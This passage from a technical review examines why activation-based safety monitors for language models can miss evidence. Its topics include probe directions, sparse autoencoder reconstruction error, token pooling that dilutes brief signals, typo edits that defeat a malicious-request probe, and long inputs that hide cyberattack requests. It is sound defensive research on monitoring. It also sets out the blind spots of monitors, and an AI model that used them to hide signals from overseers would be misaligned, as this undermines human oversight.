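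The direction of a probe's weights is therefore a poor guide to where a concept lies. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows this in a small transformer and in Llama 2 7B. Unregularised regression probes tended to point in low-variance directions that correlated slightly with the target. They predicted the target well, sometimes on new data, but pushing activations along those directions barely changed the models' behaviour. Ridge probes, with the penalty chosen to maximise the effect of such interventions, pointed in high-variance directions and did change behaviour. Their directions also nearly matched those found by a method that trains directly on the effects of interventions, without predicting the target.

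This is a reason not to read too much into quiet directions, but it doesn't show that models generally leave them unused. Xu's replacements in the weakest directions of the unembedding matrix changed which word models preferred, and Lampinen and colleagues' small networks relied on a feature with about 5% of the variance. Both findings come from interventions, and probe accuracy can't substitute for an intervention.

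### Whitening and its price in labels

Whitening removes variance from the contest altogether. It rescales activations so that the spread within each class is 1 in every direction, with no correlation between directions. Subtracting the class means then gives the best linear direction for bell-shaped classes with the same spread. In the original coordinates, that direction is

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary along each direction and which coordinates vary together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula, known as linear discriminant analysis, to measure how separable two classes are.

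Ridge regression adds a penalty α to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, which puts its direction between those given by whitening and the plain difference of means. When α is zero, the result is full whitening. As α grows, the differences between the variances matter less and the direction approaches that of μ₊ − μ₋. The difference-of-means probe that Yao and colleagues tested therefore acts like a ridge probe with an infinite penalty.

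The two extremes can point in very different directions. A lemma in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that they coincide only when the difference of means lies along a principal axis of Σ. Otherwise, their cosine similarity is guaranteed only to be at least the smallest within-class variance divided by the largest. In the thousand-direction example, that ratio is one in a million, so the guarantee is practically useless.

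Real probes diverge almost as much. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies whether a model will follow the system's instructions or the user's when they conflict. A difference-of-means direction and one corrected for covariance both separated the two outcomes cleanly, but their average cosine similarity was 0.022, hardly more than that of two unrelated vectors in a space with as many dimensions.

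A strong signal that several contrasts share can also dominate the plain difference of means. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) modified prompts in six ways and subtracted the average activations. The same component dominated all six differences, and it reflected little more than the presence of a modification. Training probes instead gave six separate directions.

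The drawback of whitening is that it amplifies thousands of empty directions along with the useful ones. Estimating Σ for activations with 5,120 dimensions means estimating about 13 million numbers, and with fewer than 5,120 activations the matrix can't even be inverted. Unlabelled activations can do most of that work, since the overall covariance gives the same direction as the within-class one. The class means still need labels. If each class supplies half of n labelled examples and Σ is known exactly, a whitened probe over m directions achieves roughly

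Δ²/√(Δ² + 4m/n),

where Δ is the d′ that it would reach with unlimited labels. The second term under the root is the noise from estimating the means in m directions. For Δ = 2, the formula gives these values of d′:

| Labelled examples | All 5,120 directions | 64 components that contain the whole signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 1.99 |
| 100,000 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

Truncation is therefore a sensible bet when labels are scarce. With 1,000 examples, a probe on 64 well-chosen components does far better than one on the full activation. But if the signal lies outside the 64 components kept, the narrower probe's d′ is zero however many labels there are, and the full-width probe does better. A developer with few labels can't easily tell which case applies, because the full-width probe that would reveal the missing signal is too noisy.

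Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, shows how many labels a probe can need. He trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each token of ordinary text. In Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which has 896 dimensions, the score was about 0.15 with anything from 150 to 450 training tokens per dimension. It rose to 0.215 with 600, or more than half a million tokens, and to 0.248 with 1,000. With 150 tokens per dimension, repeated training runs agreed closely, so their spread gave no sign that more data would help. These labels needed no human work, because the text itself shows which token came next, but half a million human judgements about deception would be much harder to collect.

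### How much of the signal is output confidence

A probe can also succeed by using information that is already available in the model's output. Carmichael's probe predicts the loss on each token, which is closely tied to the model's confidence, since a model that gives its most likely token a probability of 99% will usually have a low loss. He therefore measured the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss before and after controlling for the probability of the most likely token and the length of the activation vector. In GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average (range 43.8% to 75.8%).

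He also trained a small network to predict the loss from the final layer and controlled for its predictions too. In GPT-2, a correlation of 0.140 remained. The network therefore could not recover from the final layer some of what the probe picked up in the middle layer, though a better network might have recovered more.

Loss is close to a worst case for this kind of overlap because it depends directly on the probability of the next token. Probes for dangerous requests or deception have targets with no such direct link, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to them. Researchers should still use the same control to check how much of a monitor's score they could have predicted from the output alone before they credit the monitor with finding hidden information.

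In some models, hardly any signal remained at any layer. Pythia 1.4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B all scored around 0.1 after the first set of controls. Carmichael also tried nonlinear probes on Pythia 1.4B and Llama 3.2 3B, but these didn't raise either one to the level of the other models. Pythia 1.4B had scored 0.314 early in its training and lost most of that as its predictions improved, though nobody had trained it against a monitor. A wider probe wouldn't have helped, because these probes already read the full activation.

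Carmichael reports that the GPT-2 probe's direction lies in a low-variance part of the activations, with only 3.7% of it in the first ten principal components. But ten of 768 components would hold about 1.3% of a random direction, so the probe's direction has slightly more weight in the high-variance components than chance would give it. The two-direction example also showed that the location of a probe's weights doesn't reveal where its evidence comes from. Retraining the probe on only the first ten components would be a better test.

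The practical gain was small. When the GPT-2 probe and a plain confidence check each flagged 10% of tokens, the high-loss tokens that only the probe caught made up 10.8% of all high-loss tokens. With random flagging in place of the probe, that share would have been 8.1%.

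## What sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

A monitor built on a sparse autoencoder is harder to check than a truncated monitor, because the part it drops changes from one activation to the next. A truncated monitor drops the same directions from every activation, so a researcher can at least list them.

### From activation to features and back

The autoencoder computes feature values z from an activation x and rebuilds the activation from them:

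z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc computes a score for one feature, and the function σ sets most scores to zero. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k highest scores, while a JumpReLU autoencoder keeps every score above its feature's threshold. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the columns of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's score. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training makes the squared length of the error vector e = x − x̂ small while keeping few features active.

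Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for topic and one for danger, at right angles, each with a threshold of 1. For the activation (3, 0.4), it records 3 for topic and 0 for danger, which leaves an error of (0, 0.4). It records the same values for (3, 0), but with no error. A monitor that reads only the features must give both activations the same score, however many labels it trains on, although a linear probe on the full activation could tell them apart. At (3, 1.2), the danger feature switches on and the error disappears, so the monitor misses only the danger signals that fall below the threshold.

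Errors also arise when the dictionary has no feature for something, or when describing a text would take more active features than the autoencoder permits. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) recounts an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts are less likely to get a feature because they add little to the average squared error.

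### Three measures of dark matter

Researchers call the unreconstructed part "dark matter", but they measure it in different ways. The simplest measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the variance of e divided by the variance of x. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a fitted curve puts it at

0.186 + 2.708 · m^(−0.317),

where m is the number of features in the dictionary. The curve gives 31% for about 16,000 features and 22% for about a million. It levels off at 18.6%, though that floor is an extrapolation beyond the largest dictionary measured.

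Another measure is the added loss when x̂ replaces x inside the running model. Papers often convert it into "loss recovered", the percentage of the damage from replacing the activation with zeros that the reconstruction avoids. This can make the added loss look negligible. If the normal loss is 2.5, zeros raise it to 12 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.7, the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss even though perplexity has risen by 22%.

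The remaining measure is the nonlinear error, the part of e that no linear map can predict from x. The restriction to linear maps matters because e is a function of x, so an unrestricted map could predict all of it. If the dictionary lacks a direction v of length 1, the error contains (v·x)v, which a linear map predicts perfectly. The threshold in the example above produces an error that rises with the danger signal and then drops to zero, which a linear map can't reproduce.

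These measures can't be converted into one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how networks represent more features than they have dimensions, adds two more with the same name, but neither measures how much of an activation is missing. In an 18-layer model, error terms carried 39% of the weighted influence between input and output. In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers judged their explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

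Unexplained variance also predicts behaviour poorly. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at one site in Gemma 3 1B and tested how well the separate effects of features predict their joint effect on the output. The rank correlations between unexplained variance and two kinds of prediction error were all between −0.11 and 0.03.

### How much of the error is predictable

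In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted linear maps from activations to errors in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, training the maps on 150,000 activations and testing them on another 97,000. In their summary, about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm (its length) are linearly predictable. Across autoencoders, the scores ranged from 15 to 72% for the vector and from 70 to 95% for the squared norm. The cosine similarity between the predicted error and x was only about 0.5. It would have been 1 if the autoencoders had simply undershot, making x̂ a shrunken copy of x.

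Shi and colleagues point out that "about half" is an average over coordinates, each counted equally, rather than a share of the error's total variance. If one coordinate has variance 100 and another has variance 1, a map that predicts 90% of the variance in the first and 10% in the second averages 50% but predicts 89% of the total variance. They also caution that predictable error might not consist of interpretable features, and that the remainder might not be nonlinear structure in the model.

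Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. When they put either part back into the model alongside x̂, it recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear part therefore affects the model's predictions, but neither part was unusually important for its size in general text prediction.

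Larger dictionaries reduced the linear part of the error, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was fixed. Thresholds in the encoder produce nonlinear errors, so a better encoder might have removed this part. Engels and colleagues tried one that searches for the best features separately for each activation. It cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a better result for such methods on simulated data with known underlying features. Solving for the features one example at a time recovered combinations that ordinary encoders missed. However, the simulated data were sparse sums of features, which may not be true of a language model's activations.

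The training text also affects how much an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on about 50 million tokens of medical text and compared them with general-purpose ones for the same layer of Gemma 2. The medical autoencoders explained about 15 to 20% more variance, and a linear map could predict less of their error. Much of the linear dark matter may therefore arise because general-purpose autoencoders use their limited dictionaries to cover other subjects too. It's less clear whether the nonlinear part shrank. O'Neill and colleagues call it smaller, but they report a higher nonlinear fraction, which they define as a share of the activation's variance rather than the error's.

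A developer could similarly train an autoencoder on text resembling the misuse a monitor should catch. But this requires examples, and it might not help with behaviour they don't cover.

### Features against raw activations

In Tillman and Mossing's GPT-4o experiments, feature-based probes often beat probes on raw activations. But the best feature probe took each feature's maximum over the text, while the raw probe used only the last token. Taking the maximum greatly improved feature probes but made raw probes worse. The feature probes' advantage therefore reflects how well features suit this kind of pooling as well as how much information they retain. For harassment, a probe using ten features was competitive when training data was plentiful. But in two of four tests on text unlike the training data, feature probes did worse than raw probes that were equally accurate on familiar text. The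 gap was clearest when the probes were trained on English and tested on other languages.

Features do less well in comparisons that keep the token fixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained last-token probes on 113 yes-or-no datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each dataset, they selected the probing method with the best validation score. This was a feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including feature probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. Feature probes also did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression when labels were few, unbalanced or noisy, and when the test text differed from the training text.

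Those probes used only 16 or 128 selected features, so some of the loss could have come from selecting features rather than from the autoencoder's error. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed that ambiguity in a study of harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts from other sources, including disguised requests and harmless prompts that looked dangerous. Probes on raw activations were nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes on the full reconstruction x̂ also did significantly worse than raw probes on unfamiliar prompts. Since x̂ has as many dimensions as x and involves no selection of features, this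 is good evidence that the autoencoder discarded or distorted information relevant to harm.

Results on deception are mixed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear overall difference between features and raw activations at one layer of Gemma 2 27B, though features helped some probes detect lies told under pressure to cause harm. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features with deception-related labels did not flag strategic lying in a political game, but the overall pattern of features separated compliant from non-compliant behaviour in an insider-trading scenario.

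A labelled feature can fail to detect its concept even when the reconstruction error is zero. Suppose one feature stands for "dangerous" and another for "dangerous chemistry". To use one fewer active feature, the autoencoder can add the general danger direction to the chemistry feature's decoder column and leave the general feature off for chemistry requests. The reconstruction stays exact, but a monitor that reads only the "dangerous" feature misses all of those requests. Shi and colleagues describe a case of this, called "absorption", in Gemma 2 2B. A feature for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", because a feature specific to that word carried the information instead. A probe trained on all the features could recover it.

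### Missing evidence or poor fit

Reconstruction error can result from a poor fit and still contain safety information. If the autoencoder has no feature for a warning sign, the monitor misses the sign because of the poor fit. The error matters for monitoring if it contains evidence that the features don't already supply.

On ordinary tasks, the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct often adds little. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) improved the reconstruction of activations in a small Pythia model, but average probe accuracy over eight tasks rose only from 93.69% to 93.71%. In GPT-4o, as noted earlier, restoring the feature scores that the autoencoder sets to zero didn't help either.

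Leaving out the reconstruction error can instead make detection worse when the autoencoder has never trained on what the monitor should detect. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) trained an autoencoder only on data for calibrating a detector of unusual images. Without the error, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.837 across 40 categories.

The most striking result for a safety probe comes from Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They examined a published probe on Qwen3 8B that distinguishes correct code from code written to pass the visible tests by hardcoding the answers. A linear probe's score splits exactly into two parts,

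w·x = w·x̂ + w·e,

so they could calculate how much came from each. Of a margin of 3.84, the reconstruction supplied 1.00 and the error 2.84, or 74%. Removing the 50 features most important to the reconstructed score flipped 32.7% of the probe's verdicts on x̂ but only 2.1% of its verdicts on x.

This probe therefore relied mostly on information outside the features. Tiwari and colleagues kept the probe's original weights and didn't train a new probe on the features, so a different probe might not need that information. The margin also doesn't measure accuracy, since d′ depends on the spread of the scores as well as their size.

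### Training the same probe three ways

A more decisive test would train the same kind of probe on the features, on the error, and on both together, with the same labels, tokens and pooling. None of the comparisons above includes a probe trained on the error alone. On text like the training data, the likely outcomes are:

| What the autoencoder did with the signal | Features alone | Error alone | Both |
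|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced it fully | Good | Near chance | No gain |
| Reproduced it at 90% strength | Good | Possibly good | No gain |
| Missed it | Near chance | Good | Large gain |

The second row shows that a probe can succeed on the error alone even when the features carry the same information. If the autoencoder turns a signal of ±1 into ±0.9, the remaining ±0.1 may still be easy to read in the error, but a monitor can also read the signal from the features. The deciding comparison is between a probe on the features alone and a probe on the features and error together. Since the combined probe has more inputs, a control should pair each text's features with an error vector from an unrelated text.

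The test also needs a probe on the raw activation, especially for unfamiliar text. Suppose the features fully reproduce a danger signal during training but miss it in a new kind of request, leaving it in the error. The combined probe fails too, because its training left it with no weight on the error. The raw probe applies the same weights to the reconstruction x̂ and the error e, so it detects the signal in either. This would produce the pattern that Smith and colleagues found, in which the reconstruction was a worse basis for a probe mainly when the prompts changed.

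If the error does add evidence, a researcher could check whether the model uses it by taking two otherwise similar texts and swapping only the component of their errors that the probe reads. Removing the whole error would not isolate that evidence. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted a reconstructed circuit, but that could happen even if the error contained nothing about safety.

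## Signals that last only a few tokens

A monitor can read every direction of every activation and still lose information when it combines the readings from different tokens. How much it loses depends on how long the signal lasts.

### Averaging as a filter

Suppose a probe produces scores x₀, x₁, …, x_{N−1} at the N tokens of a text. These scores form a signal that rises and falls along the text, much as a sound recording does over time. The discrete cosine transform rewrites such a signal as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. The strength of wave k is

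f(k) = Σ xₙ · cos[π(n + ½)k/N], for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

When k = 0, the cosine is always 1, so f(0) is the sum of the scores, or N times their average. Mean pooling keeps only f(0) and discards the other N − 1 values. For a linear probe, averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, so a rise at one token and an equal fall at another cancel out. A probe that applies a nonlinear function to each token before averaging is less restricted because it can enlarge a spike first.

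A one-token spike contains all frequencies in roughly equal amounts, and averaging over N tokens keeps 1/N of its squared size. If the scores in a 1,024-token text vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful texts score 8 higher at a single token, d′ at that token is 8. Averaging shrinks the difference to 8/1,024 and the noise to 1/√1,024 = 1/32, so d′ falls to 0.25. Real scores at neighbouring tokens often rise and fall together because the tokens share a topic, so averaging removes less of the noise and d′ falls further.

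Taking the maximum across tokens preserves the spike, but limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless texts then requires a threshold of about 4.3, compared with 2.3 for a monitor that knows which token to read. A spike of 8 easily exceeds both thresholds. A spike of 3 would exceed the lower threshold 75% of the time but the higher one only about 10% of the time.

The best way to pool depends on the signal. This table shows the share of harmful texts that each method would catch at a 1% false alarm rate, assuming bell-shaped noise. The middle method divides the text into 64 blocks of 16 tokens and takes the highest block average.

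| How harmful texts differ | Average of all tokens | Highest block average | Highest single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 higher at one token | 2% | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 2 higher throughout one block | 9% | over 99.9% | 18% |
| 0.25 higher at every token | over 99.9% | 26% | 3% |

Each method works best when its window matches the length of the signal. Smoothing over 16 tokens, as Anthropic's deployed probe does, cuts the one-token spike to a sixteenth of its height but also cuts the noise to a quarter, so d′ falls only from 8 to 2.

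### Fast words and slow topics

The arithmetic matters only if activations contain useful information that changes quickly. In *Language Through a Prism*, Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020) tested this on BERT, a 2018 language model. They applied the cosine transform to each of its 768 activation coordinates along texts of up to 512 tokens, kept one of five frequency bands, and transformed the result back. Then they trained classifiers to predict three things from the filtered activation at each token: the word's part of speech, the function of the utterance in a telephone conversation (an apology, say), and the topic of a newsgroup post.

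Parts of speech were easiest to read from the fastest band, utterance functions from the middle band, and topics from the slowest. By the formula above, the fastest band covers cycles of 2 to about 8 tokens. The paper lists periods four times shorter. The slowest band contains only the average and a single half-wave across the whole input.

For topics, the slowest band did substantially better than the unfiltered activations. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the faster variation may interfere. Another likely reason is that filtering mixes tokens, so the filtered activation at one token includes evidence from the whole post.

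They also retrained BERT with the filters built in, assigning about a fifth of the coordinates to each band. A classifier identified the topic 45.1% of the time from the slowest fifth and 5.3% from the fastest, about what guessing among 20 topics would achieve. For parts of speech, the fastest fifth gave 84.1% and the slowest 16.8%. With all the coordinates, the retrained model did better than ordinary BERT on topics (51.0% against 32.2%) and utterance functions (54.0% against 47.1%), but slightly worse on parts of speech (94.4% against 95.9%). A monitor that averages over tokens would therefore work well if harm depended on the topic, but badly if it depended on a few particular words.

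Later work builds a similar separation into sparse autoencoders. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a fifth of the features to stay similar from one token to the next. Those features came to reflect topic and context, while the unconstrained ones reflected grammar. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training choose how long each feature lasts. Each feature has a running state h, which its new activation a updates at every token t:

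h(t) = λ · h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · a(t).

With λ near 0, the state follows the current token. With λ = 0.99, half of an earlier activation's effect remains after about 69 tokens. Most features ended up fast (low λ). The fast features were disproportionately active on nouns, and the slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. *FourierSampler* (2026) found a similar split in diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. In those models, nouns tended towards high frequencies, and conjunctions and prepositions towards low ones. Experiments that instruct a model to think about something have also found stronger signals on punctuation.

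Luo and colleagues tested their features on records of AI agents that had encountered a malicious instruction in an email, web page or other outside text. They ran each record through a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and used a probe on its activations to detect the instruction. At the end of the outside text, fast features and ordinary autoencoder features gave the clearest signal. At later positions, the probe's accuracy on those features fell towards chance, while the slow features retained a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later. Luo and colleagues didn't retrain the probe at the later positions, so the information may have survived there in a form it couldn't detect. Pushing activations along the slow features' directions also changed Gemma's answer when they asked whether an injection had occurred. They intervened only on Gemma, the monitoring model, and not on the agent itself.

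### When averaging costs accuracy

Factual errors often take up only a few words of an otherwise correct answer. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained detectors to find such errors using the maximum value of each learned feature over the answer. On long answers from two language models, these detectors matched or beat detectors that used the average instead, and beat probes that read a fixed token.

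They also show that averaging can slow down learning. If a feature is active on a fraction α of the tokens, and those activations have similar lengths, the squared gradient under averaging is at most about α² times its size under the maximum. For a feature active on one token in 100, that makes it at least about 10,000 times smaller. The comparison holds for one training step on one example, starting from the same weights, so it doesn't determine the final result of training.

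The maximum doesn't always work best. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), it was best for recognising social and governance themes, but the last token was best for environmental ones.

In *The Hidden States Cookbook*, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026) combined pooling with frequency filtering. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to sort customers' questions by purpose, with and without added greetings and small talk. On banking questions with small talk, averaging scored 86.4 on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms, while the last token scored 90.0 and a learned weighted average scored 90.3. But on a second dataset, averaging trailed the last token by more than six points even without small talk, so dilution by irrelevant words can't be the only reason it did worse.

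Their filter kept the slowest 40% of frequencies, which should leave an average unchanged. In three of the four test conditions, the score for averaging moved by less than 0.2 points, but on the banking questions without small talk, it fell from 88.7 to 82.2. Something other than the loss of fast signals must have caused that drop, perhaps the handling of the blank tokens that pad short texts. The learned weighted average also had its largest drop in this condition, from 90.7 to 84.5, so that result is weak evidence about frequency. Elsewhere, the filter lowered the scores of the last token, the maximum and the learned average by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The fast part of the activations probably contained some useful information, though not much.

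### Attacks inside very long inputs

Averaging fails much more severely on long text. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The training set had 3,175 prompts, almost all single short messages. To test long inputs, they surrounded harmful requests with code from public repositories and built harmless prompts in a similar way. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers chose each probe's alarm threshold without using any long inputs.

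| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of linear scores | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Highest running average of linear scores | 1.7% | 13.6% | 11.4% |
| Attention-weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 0.0% | 82.1% | 9.5% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |

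The first two rows show the effect of pooling most directly. Both probes learn their weights by averaging over short texts, but on a new input the second keeps a running average that gives the current token half the weight, and reports the highest value that average reaches. This change cut the share of missed attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the token scores contained the evidence and averaging had hidden it.

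The attention-weighted probe learns which tokens to emphasise, but in a long text it can't emphasise them enough. It gives each token a weight proportional to eˢ, where s is a learned relevance score, and the weights add up to 1. If one token's score is 10 higher than all the others', it gets 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only about 2% in a text of 900,000.

Taking maxima causes the opposite problem, because longer texts have more chances to trigger a false alarm. A threshold that gives false alarms on 1% of harmless 1,024-token texts would give them on nearly all harmless texts of 900,000 tokens, which have almost 900 times as many chances to exceed it. If the noise were bell-shaped, raising the threshold from 4.3 to 5.6 standard deviations would bring the rate back to 1%, but real scores can have many more outliers. Adding up more maxima also seems to have hurt. False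 alarms rose from 7.8% of the long harmless inputs with ten maxima to 82.1% with twenty, though these probes varied a great deal between training runs, so some of that difference may be chance.

The best compromise was a probe that takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and outputs the highest average, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.3% of long attacks and had a 1.2% false alarm rate, but training it this way took 22 times the resources. Two designs found by AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, also resembled the maximum-based probes.

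When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the chosen probe was least certain, the overall error was lower than that of the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide. The findings informed the cyberattack probes that Google deployed in Gemini. Even with better pooling, the chosen probe missed 42% of the attacks in an automated red-teaming test.

In this study, the researchers chose where to place the harmful request and how much code surrounded it. Gemini didn't arrange for the evidence to be brief, so the missed attacks show a weakness in the monitor, but not whether a model would exploit it.

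### Typos and a readout further along

Brief changes can also hide a lasting signal. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) studied how ordinary typing errors affect activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average but hardly changed its length. For comparison, activations at the end of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart in Llama's last layer. Some rotation is unavoidable because the model receives a different token. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

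A probe that reads only one token is vulnerable to typos just before that token. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate malicious requests to Llama from harmless ones, using the last token of each user message in a set of 168,440 from 29 datasets. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages, but only 85.4% after an average of 3.3 small edits per message, mostly near the end. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so someone checking that measure alone might have missed the problem.

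They then compared ways of pooling and repeated the test with a typo in every second word. The figures are the drop in detection rate, in percentage points, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

| What the probe reads | Edits near the end | Typos in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.5 | 3.8 |
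| Maximum over tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over tokens helps here because the disturbance is brief, while the evidence of malice is spread across the message. It stops helping when the disturbance is spread across the message too. A probe with a nonlinear layer lost 12.5 points when it read only the last token, so the linear probe's simplicity didn't cause its drop.

The rapid fading suggested another remedy. David and colleagues added about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, trained and read the probe at the end of that text, and removed the text before the model replied. This reduced the loss from the edits from 12.0 points to 0.6. Retraining the original probe on messages with random typing errors reduced it only to 3.7 points.

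Distance from the typo may not be the whole explanation, because the added text also raised detection on clean messages from 97.4% to 99.3%. The extra tokens may have given the model more opportunity to gather evidence from the message. The evidence was still decodable after the edits, and the original probe missed it because of which token it read. The experimenters introduced the typing errors, and none of the studies of pooling and timing described here tested whether a model would confine information to a few tokens, or move it away from the token a probe reads, to avoid detection.

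Unfamiliar data reduced these probes' accuracy more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out each dataset in turn, accuracy across the five designs fell from above 99% to between 77% and 82%, even without added typos.

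## Image classifiers: faint patterns that decide the answer

Typing errors can disrupt a probe by changing a few tokens a lot, whereas an image classifier can fail after a change spread so thinly over a picture that people don't notice it. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example. To make one, an optimiser searches for the change δ, of length at most ε, that pushes the classifier furthest towards a wrong answer.

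CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common limit on the length of a change to a photograph is ε = 0.5. Each photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a typical value changes by only 0.009. The squared length of the change is 0.25, about 0.1% of the photographs' total variance of roughly 190. Yet changes of this size cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 95% to zero, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

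That doesn't show that faint patterns contain information, because a network can be very sensitive to a meaningless change. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, with every weight either +1 or −1. Changing each value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight moves the score by 31, while changes of the same size with random signs typically move it by about 0.6. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several explanations for adversarial examples, including this accumulation, the geometry of the boundaries between classes, and a reliance on patterns that are predictive but fragile. Of these three, only the last implies that the classifier is using real information that people can't see.

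### Low-ranked components in adversarial images

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) looked for traces of adversarial changes in the principal components of the pixels. They whitened the images to give every component the same variance, then measured the spread of each image's values across the last few hundred or few thousand components (for example, from the 2,500th onwards in CIFAR-10). This measure separated adversarial images from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.00 when the optimiser had taken one large step, and 0.93 on CIFAR-10 when it had taken many small steps.

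Adversarial images therefore put unusual weight on low-ranked components, but the change need not be concentrated there. For example, a change might move an image by 0.01 along every component. That is 0.002 standard deviations along a component with a standard deviation of 5, which is too small to notice, but 10 standard deviations along a component with a standard deviation of 0.001. Whitening shows where a change is easiest to detect, which may not be where it affects the classifier.

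In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) traced the effect in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to border pixels that are nearly always blank in natural images. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. The two papers may have different results on CIFAR-10 because they used different methods to generate adversarial images.

The idea is now used mainly as a defence. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) cites earlier work in which removing low-variance components from images made classifiers harder to fool, and tests a sparse form of principal component analysis for the same purpose. Such a defence loses no useful information if the discarded components contain only noise, and a truncated monitor depends on the same assumption.

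### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested the assumption more directly. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is "non-robust".

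Because of the rescaling, a feature's usefulness doesn't depend on its variance in the original pixels, but its robustness still depends on that variance. If a feature is an image's position along a direction with standard deviation σ, a change of length ε to the image can move the rescaled feature by ε/σ. With ε = 0.5, that is 0.1 when σ = 5 and 50 when σ = 0.01. A low-variance direction may therefore predict the class perfectly, but a tiny change to the image can always reverse that prediction.

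Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features by building a training set in which only those features helped predict the label. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random, made a faint adversarial change that led a standard classifier to choose that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. The new labels looked wrong to a person, since a photograph labelled "ship" might still look exactly like a cat. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

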